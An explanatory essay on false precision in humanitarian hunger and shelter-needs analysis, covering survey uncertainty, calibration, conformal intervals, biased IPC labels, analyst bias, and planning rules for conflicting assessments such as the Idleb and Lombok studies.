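A ranked list of districts or households looks equally exact whether it comes from a careful survey or a weak model. False precision means reporting a figure, rank or map colour more exactly than the evidence allows. It usually builds up through small steps that don't look like mistakes to the people taking them.

### From a survey range to a rank

Suppose surveys estimate that 21 percent of people are in crisis in a northern district and 18 percent in a southern one. Each estimate has a standard error, the typical error from interviewing a sample instead of everyone, of 3 percentage points, which is about what a random sample of 180 people would give. The 95 percent interval for the north therefore runs from about 15 to 27 percent. Analysts use only the estimates and ignore the intervals. Because the IPC's threshold is 20 percent, they put the north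 in Phase 3 and the south in Phase 2, and a planner then ranks the north above the south.

If the errors are independent and follow a normal curve, and there is no other information about the districts, the probabilities are easy to calculate using Φ(z), the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z.

| Question | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Is the north above the 20 percent line? | Φ((21 − 20)/3) | 0.63 |
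| Is the south above the 20 percent line? | Φ((18 − 20)/3) | 0.25 |
| Is the north worse off than the south? | Φ((21 − 18)/√(3² + 3²)) | 0.76 |

The phase map shows two different colours and none of this uncertainty. The chance that both colours are right is 0.63 × 0.75, or 47 percent, so the map is slightly more likely than not to have at least one district wrong. Rounding can also change the map. A working group that rounds to the nearest 5 percent before classifying will record 20 percent for both districts and put both in Phase 3.

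Multiplying a percentage by population makes it look even more exact. If the northern district has 183,400 people on record, 21 percent of them is 38,514, but the survey supports any figure from about 28,000 to 49,000. In the guide to its online population data, the IPC (2020) tells users to treat such figures as estimates because they come from percentages. This range also assumes that the district's population is known. Where population estimates differ, guidance from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM, 2018) covers both a weighted average and a low-to-high range. The low-to-high range is safer for planning because it keeps the disagreement visible.

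Sampling error is often the smaller part of the uncertainty. The IPC manual describes a 2016 analysis of Tete, Mozambique. By the food consumption score, 44 percent of households had poor diets, a sign of Phase 4 or worse, and another 42 percent had borderline diets, a sign of Phase 3, which would put 86 percent in Phase 3 or worse. But only 33 percent were using crisis or emergency coping measures, and fewer than 10 percent were using emergency ones. The analysts chose Phase 3 because they judged that the food consumption score overstated the problem, since people there normally live on cereals and vegetables at that time of year. They may well have been right, but the two indicators are 53 percentage points apart, and interviewing more households would not have closed that gap.

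*Inside the black box*, a manuscript on the consistency of IPC assessments, finds that the vast majority follow the IPC's technical guidance, but that the guidance allows a wide range of results from the same indicators. Working groups also weigh the indicators differently from place to place, and some evidence suggests they do so over time in the same place. Some of this variation is sensible adjustment to local conditions, but a modeller who treats the labels as exact measurements will mistake differences in weighting for differences in hunger.

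According to the manuscript, two areas can both be classified as Phase 4 when 20 percent of people in one and 85 percent in the other are in that phase or worse.

### Checking probabilities against outcomes

A forecast probability of 30 percent is useful only if events given that probability happen about 30 percent of the time. To check this calibration, a team groups past forecasts with known outcomes by probability, then compares the average forecast in each group with the share of areas that were in crisis. If a model gave about 30 percent to 200 areas and 84 of them were in crisis, the actual rate was 42 percent, so the forecasts were too low.

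Some gap could arise by chance. With 200 independent forecasts, the standard error of the observed rate is √(0.3 × 0.7/200), or 3.2 points, so a gap of 12 points would be very unlikely. But areas that suffer the same drought are not independent. If the 200 forecasts hold only as much information as 20 independent ones, the standard error is 10 points and the gap could easily be due to chance. Hunger data are usually closer to the second case than you would expect from the number of rows, because neighbouring districts share shocks and stay in the same phase for months.

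A model can be well calibrated overall while overestimating rates in one country and underestimating them in another. If it assigns a probability of 30 percent to equal numbers of areas in two countries, and the actual rates are 10 and 50 percent, the combined rate will match the forecast exactly. The team should check calibration separately for each country, and for areas with and without recent surveys. Where the errors are steady, it can fit a curve that maps forecast probabilities to observed rates, then test the corrected forecasts on later months.

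Calibration also does not measure how well a model distinguishes between areas. A model that assigns every district the national crisis rate is well calibrated if that rate stays the same, but it does not help in choosing between districts.

### Building an interval from past errors

For a forecast of a share, such as the percentage of people in crisis, the equivalent check is coverage, which is how often the forecast interval contains the value later measured in surveys. Many models have poor coverage, as XGBoost did in the test by Kopp and colleagues.

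Split conformal prediction bases its intervals on the model's errors on past cases rather than on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. The team divides its past cases into two sets, trains the model on one and uses it to predict the outcomes in the other. For an interval with coverage of 1 − α, the team takes the kth smallest of the n absolute errors in the second set, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. It then adds this error to and subtracts it from each new prediction to get the ends of the interval.

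With 19 past districts and 90 percent coverage, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 9 points and the model predicts 22 percent for a new district, the interval is 13 to 31 percent. If the new district is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th when added to the 19 past errors, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest past error. This holds even if the model is poor, though the intervals will then be wide. For 99 percent coverage, k would be 20, but there are only 19 past errors, so the team would need at least 99 past cases.

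The guarantee depends on the new case being exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that its error is no more likely to be large or small than theirs. A new war breaks this condition. Suppose the model's past errors averaged zero and 90 percent of them were within 9 percentage points. If it underestimates need in a newly besieged city by 10 points on average, with the same spread, the interval of plus or minus 9 points will contain the true share only about 43 percent of the time, and the team could not detect this from the past data.

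Even when the condition holds, the 90 percent coverage is an average over all areas. If one area in eight is a conflict zone, intervals that cover 95 percent of values in calm areas and only 55 percent in conflict zones still cover 90 percent overall. Calculating errors separately for conflict zones helps, but a 90 percent interval needs at least nine comparable past cases, and districts in the same war don't count as separate cases. Holding out whole conflicts for testing gives a more realistic estimate of how the model will perform in the next one.

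A basic conformal interval also has the same width everywhere, whereas a planner would want a model's confidence to fall when conditions are unusual. Utkar (2026), in *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice*, reports that this happened in a flood-warning project in Bangladesh when extreme weather departed from past patterns. Utkar writes for the AI developer Omdena and gives no figures, so the account is weak evidence of how well the system worked. It is more persuasive about a failure in crisis forecasting projects, where places with incomplete data sometimes appeared to be at less risk than they were. Analysts learned to flag these places for closer review instead of giving them lower priority.

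### Missing inputs and biased labels

Filling a gap in the data with a single value hides the uncertainty about the missing value. Multiple imputation fills each gap several times with plausible values drawn from a model of the observed data, then repeats the analysis on each completed dataset.

Suppose the northern estimate of 21 percent came from a model that needs a food price nobody recorded. Five plausible prices give crisis shares of 17, 19, 21, 23 and 25 percent, each with a standard error of 3 points. The combined estimate is the average, 21 percent, and its variance is:

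T = W + (1 + 1/m)B

W is the average squared standard error (9), B is the variance between the estimates (10), and m is the number of completed datasets (5). T is therefore 21, and the standard error is √21, or 4.6 points. Using the average price alone would have given a standard error of 3 points. The larger standard error makes the 95 percent interval at least 50 percent wider. The chance that the district is above the 20 percent line falls only from 63 to 59 percent because the estimate is so close to the line.

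The standard method assumes that prices are missing at random. Where fighting has closed the markets, the team can instead raise the imputed prices by 10, 20 and 50 percent in turn and report how much the estimate changes.

None of these methods corrects a bias that all the labels share. A conformal interval, for example, is designed to contain the label a working group would assign, not the true share of people who are hungry. If every label is 5 points too low, an interval of plus or minus 9 points that contains the label 90 percent of the time contains the true share only about 76 percent of the time. A model that predicts the labels more accurately lowers that figure, because its interval is narrower but still centered too low. If plus or minus 3.3 points is enough to contain the label 90 percent of the time, the interval contains the true share only about 20 percent of the time.

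Evidence suggests that IPC labels undercount people in crisis, and the problem is not limited to borderline areas. A rough calculation in *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* attributes only about 6.5 percent of the people missed to the shortage of assessments just above the 20 percent line. In some areas, the official share was as much as 40 percentage points below the average of the indicators. Because the error appears to be in one direction, widening the interval equally in both directions would misrepresent it. The team can instead report a second estimate that assumes higher labels and state that assumption beside it.

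### Ranges, probabilities and ranks

The northern district's result can go into a report in at least three ways, and each suits a different decision.

| What the report states | Useful for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 27 percent of people are in crisis | Budgets and stocks | How likely the district is to be above a given line |
| 63 percent chance of being above 20 percent | Triggers tied to that line | How far above it the district might be |
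| 76 percent chance of being worse off than the south | Choosing between districts | Whether either district is in crisis |

A range needs a stated probability, or readers have to guess what it means. FEWS NET's *Food Assistance Outlook Brief* (2026), published in June, projected that 20.0 to 20.99 million people in Sudan and 5.0 to 5.99 million in Syria would need food aid in December. The brief gives no probability for its ranges. They are a million wide for the countries with the most people in need, half a million wide for many countries with fewer, and 250,000 wide where fewer than a million people need aid. This regularity suggests that they are reporting bands, which avoid false precision, and not statistical intervals. Sudan's band is about 5 percent of its estimate and Syria's is about 18 percent, though there is no obvious reason why need in Sudan should be nearly four times easier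 to measure.

The brief also shows that a map can omit a serious risk. FEWS NET reports a "risk of Famine" when famine is likely under a credible alternative scenario but is not the most likely outcome. In June it gave this warning for Sudan, South Sudan and Somalia. Its regular maps leave this risk out to keep the most likely scenario clear. A model trained on the map colours would therefore have no information about these warnings, and a planner who looks only at the map would miss them.

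To measure the uncertainty in the ranks, the team can draw thousands of plausible values for every district from the estimates and their errors, rank the districts each time, and count how often each one falls in the group that would receive aid. Suppose an eastern district has an estimate of 27 percent, also with a standard error of 3 points. It has a 92 percent chance of being worse off than the north and a 98 percent chance of being worse off than the south. If there is money for only one district, the choice of the east is fairly secure, but the choice of a second district would be much less certain, because the north has only a 76 percent chance of being worse off than the south.

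If the same questionnaire makes both northern and southern families understate their hunger, both estimates are too low, but their order may still be right. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in the two estimates, the standard error of the difference falls from 4.2 to 3 points, and the chance that the north is worse off rises from 76 to 84 percent. An agency can therefore have good grounds for a ranking even when the totals are doubtful. This does not hold if the bias varies between districts, for instance because one is under siege.

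### How crisis analysts handle flawed data

Reporting uncertainty helps only if the people who receive the report act on it. Paulus, Fathi and colleagues (2022) tested this in a workshop in The Hague in January 2020, described in *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management*. The 24 participants included 21 with crisis work experience, from organizations such as the Red Cross, MapAction and the US State Department. They worked in three groups, each responsible for a fictional country with an epidemic, using altered data from the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak in West Africa.

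The researchers hid the worst-hit district by giving each analyst only one month of its data. In one country, that district had 310 cases over four months, more than any other, but the analyst with the first month saw only 5, the fewest of any district. The analysts could find the true total only by merging their files. They had two and a half hours to prepare maps and tables, and decision-makers then joined them for an hour to decide where to put treatment centres.

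All three groups noticed that their case data differed, but none corrected the differences. In some cases one member uploaded a partial file to a shared folder and everyone else used it. One group told the others about the problem, but all three still presented incomplete figures. No group noticed that only one member had data on hospital beds. When the decision-makers asked whether the data were trustworthy, they heard that group members had received different datasets. One of them said "Indecision kills," and they went ahead.

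Paulus and colleagues then offered participants ten more datasets, each described in one sentence. Five supported the group's choice of priority district and five opposed it. The 17 people in the analysis asked for an average of 2.94 supporting and 1.82 opposing datasets. The difference was statistically significant, and the researchers interpret it as confirmation bias.

The failure to merge the files is the most striking result, since the correct answer was available to the groups and required no statistics, but it comes from only three groups. The researchers attribute the failure to time pressure and a wish for harmony within the groups. The experiment can't show what caused it, because no comparison group worked without a deadline.

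*The influence of cognitive bias on crisis decision-making* (Paulus, de Vries and colleagues, 2022) found no confirmation bias among experts in a separate set of online experiments, which compared 460 members of the public, 50 government and non-profit workers and 21 crisis experts. The experts selected slightly more articles that opposed their earlier decision than supported it (1.67 against 1.38), but the difference was not significant. The tasks may explain the contrast with the workshop. Online participants decided whether to help a company test a new AI and satellite tool, while people in the workshop had just made a decision together under pressure and may have felt more attached to it. The online study also doesn't show that experts resist confirmation bias better than others, because the difference between the three groups was not significant.

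The experts were susceptible to framing and anchoring. When the researchers described a choice in terms of lives saved, 9 of 12 experts preferred the certain option to the gamble, compared with only 2 of 9 when the description used lives lost. In another task, experts estimated the average UN COVID-19 allocation per country after seeing either the smallest allocation, $60,000, or the largest, $58 million. The average estimate was $11.4 million among those who saw the smallest and $18.0 million among those who saw the largest.

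Given these results, an agency should expect some readers to react differently to "a 63 percent chance of crisis" and "a 37 percent chance of no crisis", even though the two forecasts are the same. It could print both. It could also put the range before the central figure, so that readers do not fix on a single number first. Both ideas are plausible, but neither experiment tested them.

The format also matters for IPC working groups, since their undercount was larger where the indicators diverged more. If a group could record a range of shares and the reasons for the disagreement, it might face less pressure to resolve doubt in one direction.

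### Summaries written by language models

Many decision-makers never see the survey tables and instead read summaries, some of which language models now write. About 70 percent of humanitarian workers say they use AI tools every week, but fewer than a quarter of organisations have a formal AI policy, according to figures cited in *How are humanitarian organisations using AI for research, information management*, a report by Edwards, Cryan and Ali-Asghar-Lokhandwala, master's students at the London School of Economics. The report describes how ACCORD, an Austrian Red Cross department that collects information on conditions in asylum seekers' home countries, uses a customised version of ChatGPT to draft short summaries in English and German. Staff check the drafts for style and errors, and have found and corrected invented details.

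A check for invented details would not catch a summary that omits a disagreement between sources. Suppose one field report estimates that 4,000 people in a camp lack clean water and another estimates 11,000. A summary could give only the first figure or say "thousands" without inventing anything, but either version would leave a planner unaware that one estimate is nearly three times the other. Edwards and colleagues describe human review of summaries but do not report measuring how often summaries omit such disagreements, and it is unclear whether anyone tested for this on humanitarian field reports in 2025 or 2026.

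An agency can run such a test itself. It could assemble 100 small sets of real field reports, plant a contradiction in 50 of them, and have the model summarise all 100. Reviewers would count how many of the 50 summaries give both figures with their sources and dates, and how many of the other 50 report a disagreement that doesn't exist. Staff should summarise the same sets, because people drop contradictions too, as the workshop in The Hague showed. Even if the model preserves all 50 contradictions, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6 percent, so the summary should link each figure to its source report.

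## Planning when needs assessments contradict each other

When a report shows that two assessments disagree, the agency still has to decide how much to build. In one Syrian subdistrict, estimates of the displaced share of the population ran from 15 to 74 percent. Assuming a population of 100,000, building shelter for the average of 44,500 people would leave 29,500 places empty if the low estimate is right, or 29,500 people without shelter if the high one is.

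Whether building for the average is a good compromise depends on how bad each kind of error is. If an empty place and an unsheltered person count equally, the average gives the smallest worst error. If leaving one person without shelter is as bad as paying for three empty places, building for the average risks a loss equivalent to 88,500 empty places, and building for the highest estimate risks 59,000. The agency can reduce the worst loss to 44,250 by building 59,250 places. In general, if the low estimate is L, the high estimate is H, and one unsheltered person is as bad as r empty places, the worst loss is smallest when the agency builds (L + rH)/(1 + r) places.

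This rule minimises the largest regret, where regret is the difference between the result of a decision and the best result the planner could have achieved by knowing the true situation. It works well here because an agency can build any number of shelter places between the two estimates. If the sources disagree about where people are, a compromise may not work, because a shelter halfway between two towns may be too far from both.

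### One shelter and two possible sites

Suppose an agency can build one shelter for 600 people, at site A or site B, and people cannot travel between the sites. Source 1 estimates that 900 people need shelter at A and 300 at B. Source 2 estimates 200 at A and 700 at B. If source 1 is right, the shelter would house 600 people at A or 300 at B. If source 2 is right, it would house 200 at A or 600 at B.

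| Rule | Site A | Site B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average need | 550 | 500 | A |
| Highest single estimate of need | 900 | 700 | A |
| Most people housed on average | 400 | 450 | B |
| Most people housed in the worse case | 200 | 300 | B |
| Fewest people left out in the worse case | 700 | 900 | A |
| Smallest largest regret | 400 | 300 | B |

Averaging needs favours A because it counts all 900 people there, although the shelter can hold only 600. Averaging the number of people housed accounts for the capacity and favours B. This second approach is called stochastic programming when it is applied to many possible situations instead of two. The planner generates a set of scenarios, each giving a possible level of need at every site, and chooses the plan with the best average result. When sources disagree, planners usually pool the scenarios from all of them.

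Worst-case planning gives a different answer depending on whether the planner counts people housed or people left without shelter. A shelter at B is better on the first count because it houses at least 300 people, against 200 for A. A is better on the second, since it never leaves more than 700 people without shelter, while B leaves 900 if source 1 is right. Regret is the same under both counts because the total need under each source does not depend on where the shelter goes. An agency planning for the worst case therefore has to define it before running the model.

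### Grouping scenarios by the plans they lead to

Grass and colleagues objected to combining estimates before planning, because the planner then can't see which decisions the sources agree on. Their method has five steps.

The first step generates scenarios separately for each source. It builds a triangular distribution for each place, with a minimum, a maximum, and the source's estimate as the most likely value. Each scenario contains one random value from each place's distribution.

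The second step finds the best plan for each scenario, as if the planner knew that it would happen, and then measures how costly it would be to confuse one scenario with another. Let x(s) be the best plan for scenario s, and φ(x, s) the number of people that plan x houses in that scenario. The opportunity-cost distance between scenarios s and t is:

d(s, t) = [φ(x(s), s) − φ(x(t), s)] + [φ(x(t), t) − φ(x(s), t)]

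In the two-site example, planning for source 2 when source 1 is right loses 600 − 300 = 300 places, and the opposite mistake loses 600 − 200 = 400, so the distance is 700. By contrast, a scenario with 5,000 people in need at A and 500 at B differs from source 1's estimate of 900 and 300 by thousands of people, but the distance between them is zero because A is the best site in both.

The third step is the machine learning part, in which a clustering algorithm groups the scenarios so that distances are small within a cluster and large between clusters. The researchers chose the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which compares each scenario's distance from its own cluster with its distance from other clusters.

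The fourth step examines the clusters in two ways. One measure compares the plans using the Hamming distance, which is the share of sites on which two plans differ. If there are five possible sites and one plan opens sites 1, 2 and 3 while another opens 2, 3 and 4, they differ on sites 1 and 4, so the distance is 0.4. Grass and colleagues average this distance over pairs of scenarios, rescale it and call the result the "decision level of agreement". The name is misleading, because the score is 0 when all the plans are identical and rises as they disagree.

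The other measure shows how mixed the sources are within a cluster. If πₖ is the share of a cluster's scenarios that come from source k, the measure is the entropy H = −Σ πₖ log πₖ. With two sources, it is 0 when all the scenarios come from one source, 0.56 when 10 come from one and 30 from the other, and 0.69 when each supplies half. In a mixed cluster, scenarios from different sources lead to similar plans, even if their estimates differ.

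The fifth step gives each scenario a weight and chooses the plan that houses the most people on weighted average. The weight is the product of two parts, rescaled to average 1 over all scenarios:

- log(K)/4 + H, where K is the number of sources, so scenarios in mixed clusters count for more.
- 1/4 plus the chance that two random scenarios from the same source fall into different clusters, so a source whose scenarios lead to many different plans counts for more.

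Grass and colleagues first tested the method on five invented sources with 200 scenarios each. They measured the gap between a plan and each source's own best plan, in people housed if that source was right, and added the gaps for all five sources:

| How far apart the sources were | Total gap, plan based on average needs | Total gap, clustering method |
|---|---|---|
| Close | 24,853 | 734 |
| Medium | 53,098 | 381 |
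| Wide | 6,003 | 598 |

These large improvements are measured against a weak comparator, a plan based on average needs. As the two-site example shows, such a plan can favour the wrong site because it ignores capacity. The synthetic tests did not include ordinary stochastic programming, which avoids this mistake. They also don't support the researchers' conclusion that the method is most useful when estimates range widely, since the improvement was smallest in the wide case. In that case, the sources disagreed about the level of need but largely agreed on where to put shelters.

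### Shelters in Idleb

The test used two real assessments of shelter needs in Idleb from summer 2018. The UN's Humanitarian Needs Overview (HNO) drew on 95,000 household surveys across Syria, while REACH interviewed three to seven key informants in each location. The model allowed up to ten shelters across 26 subdistricts and used 500 scenarios from each assessment. Each shelter had room for 80,000 people from within 35 kilometres.

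The best plan for HNO and the best plan for REACH shared only three of their ten sites. Of the nine clusters, eight contained only HNO scenarios, and the ninth contained all the REACH scenarios and one HNO scenario. Since the clusters barely mixed the two sources, the first part of the weight made hardly any difference. The second part was 1.10 for HNO, whose scenarios were spread over many clusters, and 0.25 for REACH. After rescaling, each HNO scenario had a weight of 1.60 and each REACH scenario had a weight of 0.40.

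The researchers then drew 5,000 new scenarios from each source to compare the plans:

| Plan | Gap if HNO is right | Gap if REACH is right | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average needs | 1 | 22,789 | 22,790 |
| Ordinary stochastic programming | 6 | 583 | 589 |
| Clustering method | 0 | 68 | 68 |

The clustering method would house 6 more people than ordinary stochastic programming if HNO was right and 515 more if REACH was right. The shelters had room for 800,000, so even the larger gain is less than 0.1 percent of capacity.

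The mathematics also gives reason to doubt that reweighting caused the gain. The total gap is the number of people housed by the sources' own best plans minus the number housed by the plan being tested. The first number is fixed, so minimising the total gap is the same as maximising the average number housed over both sources. Ordinary stochastic programming on the pooled scenarios already does this when each source has the same number of equally likely scenarios. *Handling Ambiguity in Stochastic Humanitarian Supply Chain Network Design* (Daneshvar, Jena and Rei, 2024) shows the same equivalence for its own version of the problem. Given enough scenarios and an exact solution, no reweighting can achieve a smaller total gap than pooling. The clustering plan's small lead probably came from the limited sample of 500 scenarios per source, or from a solver that stopped before finding the best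 plan.

The weights are also hard to defend on other grounds. Grass and colleagues first assumed equal confidence in both assessments. They then judged REACH more credible because the plans in its cluster were more alike, but gave HNO four times the weight because they considered its greater uncertainty more realistic. Much of that uncertainty came from the modellers, who generated ranges around the single figure that HNO and REACH each supplied per subdistrict. This makes the extra weight harder to justify as a hedge, although giving more weight to an uncertain source can be reasonable.

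*A Machine Learning Approach to deal with Ambiguity*, an earlier working paper on the same case by Grass, Ortmann and colleagues (2021), explains how they did this. They drew the width of each range at random, from plus or minus 10 percent to plus or minus 60 percent, and then widened the two sources' ranges until they at least touched. In the subdistrict of Bennsh, for instance, HNO's range ended at about 9,500 people before the widening, and REACH's began above 17,000.

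The working paper allowed 100,000 people per shelter and a distance of 50 kilometres. With these settings, the plans based on HNO were more consistent, and the researchers judged HNO the more credible source. Both versions used the same needs assessments, so this measure of credibility evidently depends on assumptions about shelters that are unrelated to survey quality. The total gaps were 402 for clustering, 541 for ordinary stochastic programming and 1,159 for average needs, so the gain over ordinary stochastic programming was again tiny.

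Part of the disagreement arose because HNO estimated shelter needs separately for each subdistrict, while REACH published a single rate of 56 percent, which the researchers multiplied by each subdistrict's population. In the REACH figures, a bombed town and an undamaged one therefore had the same share of people in need. These figures may have been a useful check on the total, but they contained almost no information about how need varied from place to place, which a planner choosing sites most needs to know. A planner who noticed this would have had good reason to trust HNO more about where the need was, even without a clustering analysis.

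The descriptive part of the method is more useful than the weights. It showed that 2 sites were in the best plan for more than 80 percent of scenarios and 10 were in it for fewer than 20 percent, while inclusion of the other 14 depended heavily on the scenario. But an agency should not rule out the 10 rarely chosen sites on this basis, because a site that is seldom in the best plan for a single scenario can still be part of a plan that does fairly well in all of them. The final clustering plan included three of the 10 (Sanjar, Harim and Salqin) as a hedge.

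### Four planning rules after an earthquake

Daneshvar and colleagues asked which rule works best when two sources disagree in different ways. They used data from the 2018 earthquakes on the Indonesian island of Lombok, with 349 groups of displaced people. Their model first chose warehouses, distribution centres and vehicles within a budget, then distributed shelter materials, food and hygiene packs over four weeks. It penalised each unit of unmet need, which could also increase need the following week.

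For a plan x, let Pᵢ(x) be the average penalty over the scenarios from source i, and Pᵢ* the lowest average penalty that any plan can achieve for that source. The four rules were:

| Rule | What it minimises |
|---|---|
| Pooling | The sum of Pᵢ(x) over all sources |
| Worst scenario | The highest penalty in any single scenario |
| Worst source | The largest Pᵢ(x) |
| Largest regret | The largest Pᵢ(x) − Pᵢ* |

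The worst-source rule tends to follow whichever source is more pessimistic. Suppose one source estimates that 10,000 people need food, another estimates 2,000, and the agency has food for 3,000. Under any plan, at least 7,000 people go without if the first source is right, and at most 2,000 do if the second is right. The worst case therefore always comes from the first source, so the second has no influence on the plan. Subtracting Pᵢ* removes the shortage that no plan could prevent, so the regret rule can use both sources.

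The researchers created 20 versions of the problem by varying the groups, possible warehouses and budget. They tested each version under four patterns of disagreement: wide ranges that did not overlap, wide ranges that did, narrow ranges with a gap between them, and narrow ranges without a gap. The average results, with penalties in millions, were:

| Rule | Penalty if the pessimistic source is right | Penalty if the optimistic source is right | Mean penalty | Mean gap to the best rule |
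|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 211.26 | 71.40 | 141.33 | 45.42 |
| Worst scenario | 219.94 | 75.65 | 147.79 | 24.29 |
| Worst source | 209.69 | 76.15 | 142.92 | 25.18 |
| Largest regret | 222.11 | 67.88 | 144.99 | 18.44 |

Daneshvar and colleagues recommend the regret rule for an agency that trusts both sources equally and doesn't know how their estimates relate. It had the smallest mean gap and came closest to the best result in most cases. For an agency that leans towards the pessimistic source, they recommend the worst-source rule. When the ranges were narrow, both pooling and the regret rule always gave efficient compromises, meaning no other rule did better under one source without doing worse under the other.

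The penalties give less support to the regret rule. Its penalty was 5 percent lower than pooling's when the optimistic source was right and 5 percent higher when the pessimistic source was right. Penalties were larger in the pessimistic case, so pooling had the lower mean penalty in all four patterns.

The last two columns also contradict each other. The researchers define a rule's gap as its penalty minus the lowest penalty among the four rules in the same case. If both columns average over the same cases, the rule with the lowest mean penalty must also have the smallest mean gap, but pooling has the lowest mean penalty and the largest mean gap. The columns may cover different cases, since the researchers excluded those in which the best and worst rules differed by less than 2 percent. Until someone resolves this, the argument for the regret rule depends more on its logic than on these averages.

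Both sources in this test were simulations, and the first was always more pessimistic. When real assessments disagree, one is often higher in some places and lower in others, as with HNO and REACH. The test also gave both sources equal confidence, with unequal confidence left to future work.

### Planning for a range of probabilities

Pooling treats the two sources as equally likely to be right, and worst-case planning makes no assumption about how likely each one is. Distributionally robust optimisation lies between them: the planner specifies a set of plausible probabilities that each source is right, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case average result across that set.

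In the two-site example, let w be the probability that source 1 is right. A shelter at A houses 200 + 400w people on average, and one at B houses 600 − 300w. If the planner believes w is between 40 and 70 percent, a shelter at A houses at least 360 people on average and one at B at least 390, so B is the better choice. The method becomes ordinary pooling if the planner considers only w = 50 percent, and worst-case planning if the planner considers every value from 0 to 100 percent.

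With many scenarios, the set usually includes all probabilities within some distance of a best guess. Caunhye and Alem (2021), in *Practicable Robust Stochastic Optimization under Divergence Measures*, used this approach to plan stocks of food, water and other supplies in Brazil. They used ten disaster scenarios, each with an estimated probability of 10 percent, and allowed any one probability to rise to 30 percent. They then tested the plans under 50 random sets of probabilities, using a score that combined the needs met with how fairly supplies were shared.

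The robust plan scored 4 percent lower on average than ordinary stochastic programming (3,476 against 3,627), but its results varied about 14 percent less. Its worst score was only 3 percent better (2,159 against 2,099). The test favoured the robust plan because the random probabilities stayed within the 30 percent limit it was designed for. An agency might still accept a slightly lower average for more predictable results, but the plan added little protection against bad outcomes.

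A set that is too wide can lead to worse plans. In *Robust Stochastic Optimization with Rare-Event Modeling*, Caunhye and Alem (2021) compared models for planning shelters for floods and landslides near Rio de Janeiro. Two standard distributionally robust models did worse on average than all the others, including ordinary stochastic programming, and their results varied more. These two models allowed need in each town to take any value within broad limits, so they reserved a lot of space in towns that were usually safe but had been badly hit in the 2011 disaster. Models that treated such disasters as rare did best, although the test also gave them a low probability.

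### When sources are not equally credible

A planner rarely knows the exact probability that a source is right, but often doesn't need to. In the two-site example, a shelter at either site would house the same number of people on average when 200 + 400w = 600 − 300w, where w is the planner's confidence in source 1. This gives w = 57 percent, so B is the better site unless the planner's confidence is at least that high. Colleagues whose estimates range from 30 to 50 percent don't need to agree on a number, because B is better throughout that range. In Idleb, the weights amounted to 80 percent for HNO. A weight that high on source 1 would move the shelter in the example from B to A, so starting with equal confidence can affect the decision if the model later abandons that assumption.

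Estimating credibility from field data is difficult. The Assessment Capacities Project (ACAPS, 2015), a humanitarian analysis group, examined staff ratings of how confident they were in data from Syrian subdistricts. Ratings for population, displacement and different kinds of need tended to rise and fall together. But most subdistricts had only one enumerator, so ACAPS could not tell whether a low rating was due to the enumerator's ability, the person who debriefed them, or the difficulty of working there. To separate these causes, an agency would need several enumerators to assess some of the same places.

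Two assessments can also agree because they rely on the same data. In Syria, the CCCM cluster, the group of agencies that coordinates displacement camps, collects figures that others reuse. REACH (2025) listed them as background data for a survey on whether displaced people planned to move. UNHCR also uses CCCM data in its overview of displacement in Syria, and warns that its figures are not final because field reporting is inconsistent across the country. Earlier in the war, ACAPS published regular reports with displacement figures from numerous other sources, according to *Internal displacement and the Syrian crisis*. An agency that treated such a report and its sources as separate evidence would count some estimates twice.

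If two estimates each have a typical error of 10 percentage points, averaging them reduces the typical error to about 7 points when their errors are independent, but only to about 9.5 when the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging does not reduce any bias that both estimates share.

Double counting can also change the decision. Suppose a third report in the two-site example copies source 1's figures. Averaging all three equally gives 467 people housed at A and 400 at B, so the preferred site changes to A without any new information. The regret rule still chooses B, because the copy adds no new situation and the largest regrets stay the same. The clustering method is vulnerable to double counting because it gives more weight to clusters that contain several sources. Two sources that repeat the same faulty camp list would get extra weight for agreeing.

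A source may have a motive to distort its figures. Suppose source 2 is a local authority that wants the shelter at B and raises its estimate there from 700 to 5,000. A planner who goes by average need, or by the highest estimate, will then switch from A to B. Rules that count people housed are unaffected, because the shelter still holds only 600. But a source can also distort the results of these rules by understating need at the site it doesn't favor. If source 1 wants the shelter at A and lowers its estimate for B from 300 to 100, the average number housed at B falls to 350 and the largest regret there rises to 500. A planner using either pooling or the regret rule will then choose A.

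The regret rule resists copied assessments but is especially vulnerable to a single invented one, which can determine the largest regret. Under reweighting by spread, a source could gain influence by reporting wider ranges. To check for either problem, a planner can remove each source in turn and see whether the chosen sites change. If one source with a known interest decides the outcome, the planner should find out how it produced its figures before relying on any rule. If every source misses the same people, for instance because none can enter a besieged town, no rule for combining the sources will add those people to the plan. The Idleb study calculates its gaps by comparing plans with the sources' own estimates, not with a count of people who needed shelter.

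### What agencies do with conflicting estimates

It is unclear whether any agency has used the clustering method or the regret rule to choose real sites, or whether anyone has tested them on a new pair of conflicting assessments since 2024. The Idleb study was a retrospective analysis of 2018, and the Lombok study used simulated sources. Such tests are still needed. UNHCR (2026) reported a CCCM cluster estimate that 5.54 million people were still displaced within Syria in March 2026.

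Analysts in the field often report the disagreement instead of resolving it with a formula. ACAPS says it states how confident it is, points out missing information and presents the different sides when the evidence allows no clear conclusion. It prefers a timely analysis with caveats to none.

A planner can present sites in the same way, by solving the problem separately for each source and comparing the plans. In Idleb, the HNO and REACH plans both included Ma'arrat An Nu'man, Dana and Darkosh. An agency could have opened shelters in those three subdistricts with little risk of regret while it investigated why the two assessments differed on the other seven sites.

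## Deciding who has priority and where to set the cutoff

A model can estimate how likely a family is to go hungry, or how many people in a town need shelter. Who should get aid first also depends on what the agency is trying to achieve, so people who accept every estimate can still disagree about where the aid should go.

### The worst off, the largest gain or the largest number

Suppose an agency has $120,000, which it can spend in only one of three places, and nobody disputes these figures:

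| Place | People the money can help | Risk of death without aid | Risk of death with aid | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besieged camp | 300 | 10% | 8% | 6 |
| Town | 600 | 5% | 1% | 24 |
| Farming district | 1,200 | 1% | 0.5% | 6 |

An agency that gives priority to the worst off will choose the camp, one that gives priority to those who would gain most will choose the town, and one that wants to reach the most people will choose the farming district. Better data could change the figures, but the agency would still have to decide which principle to follow.

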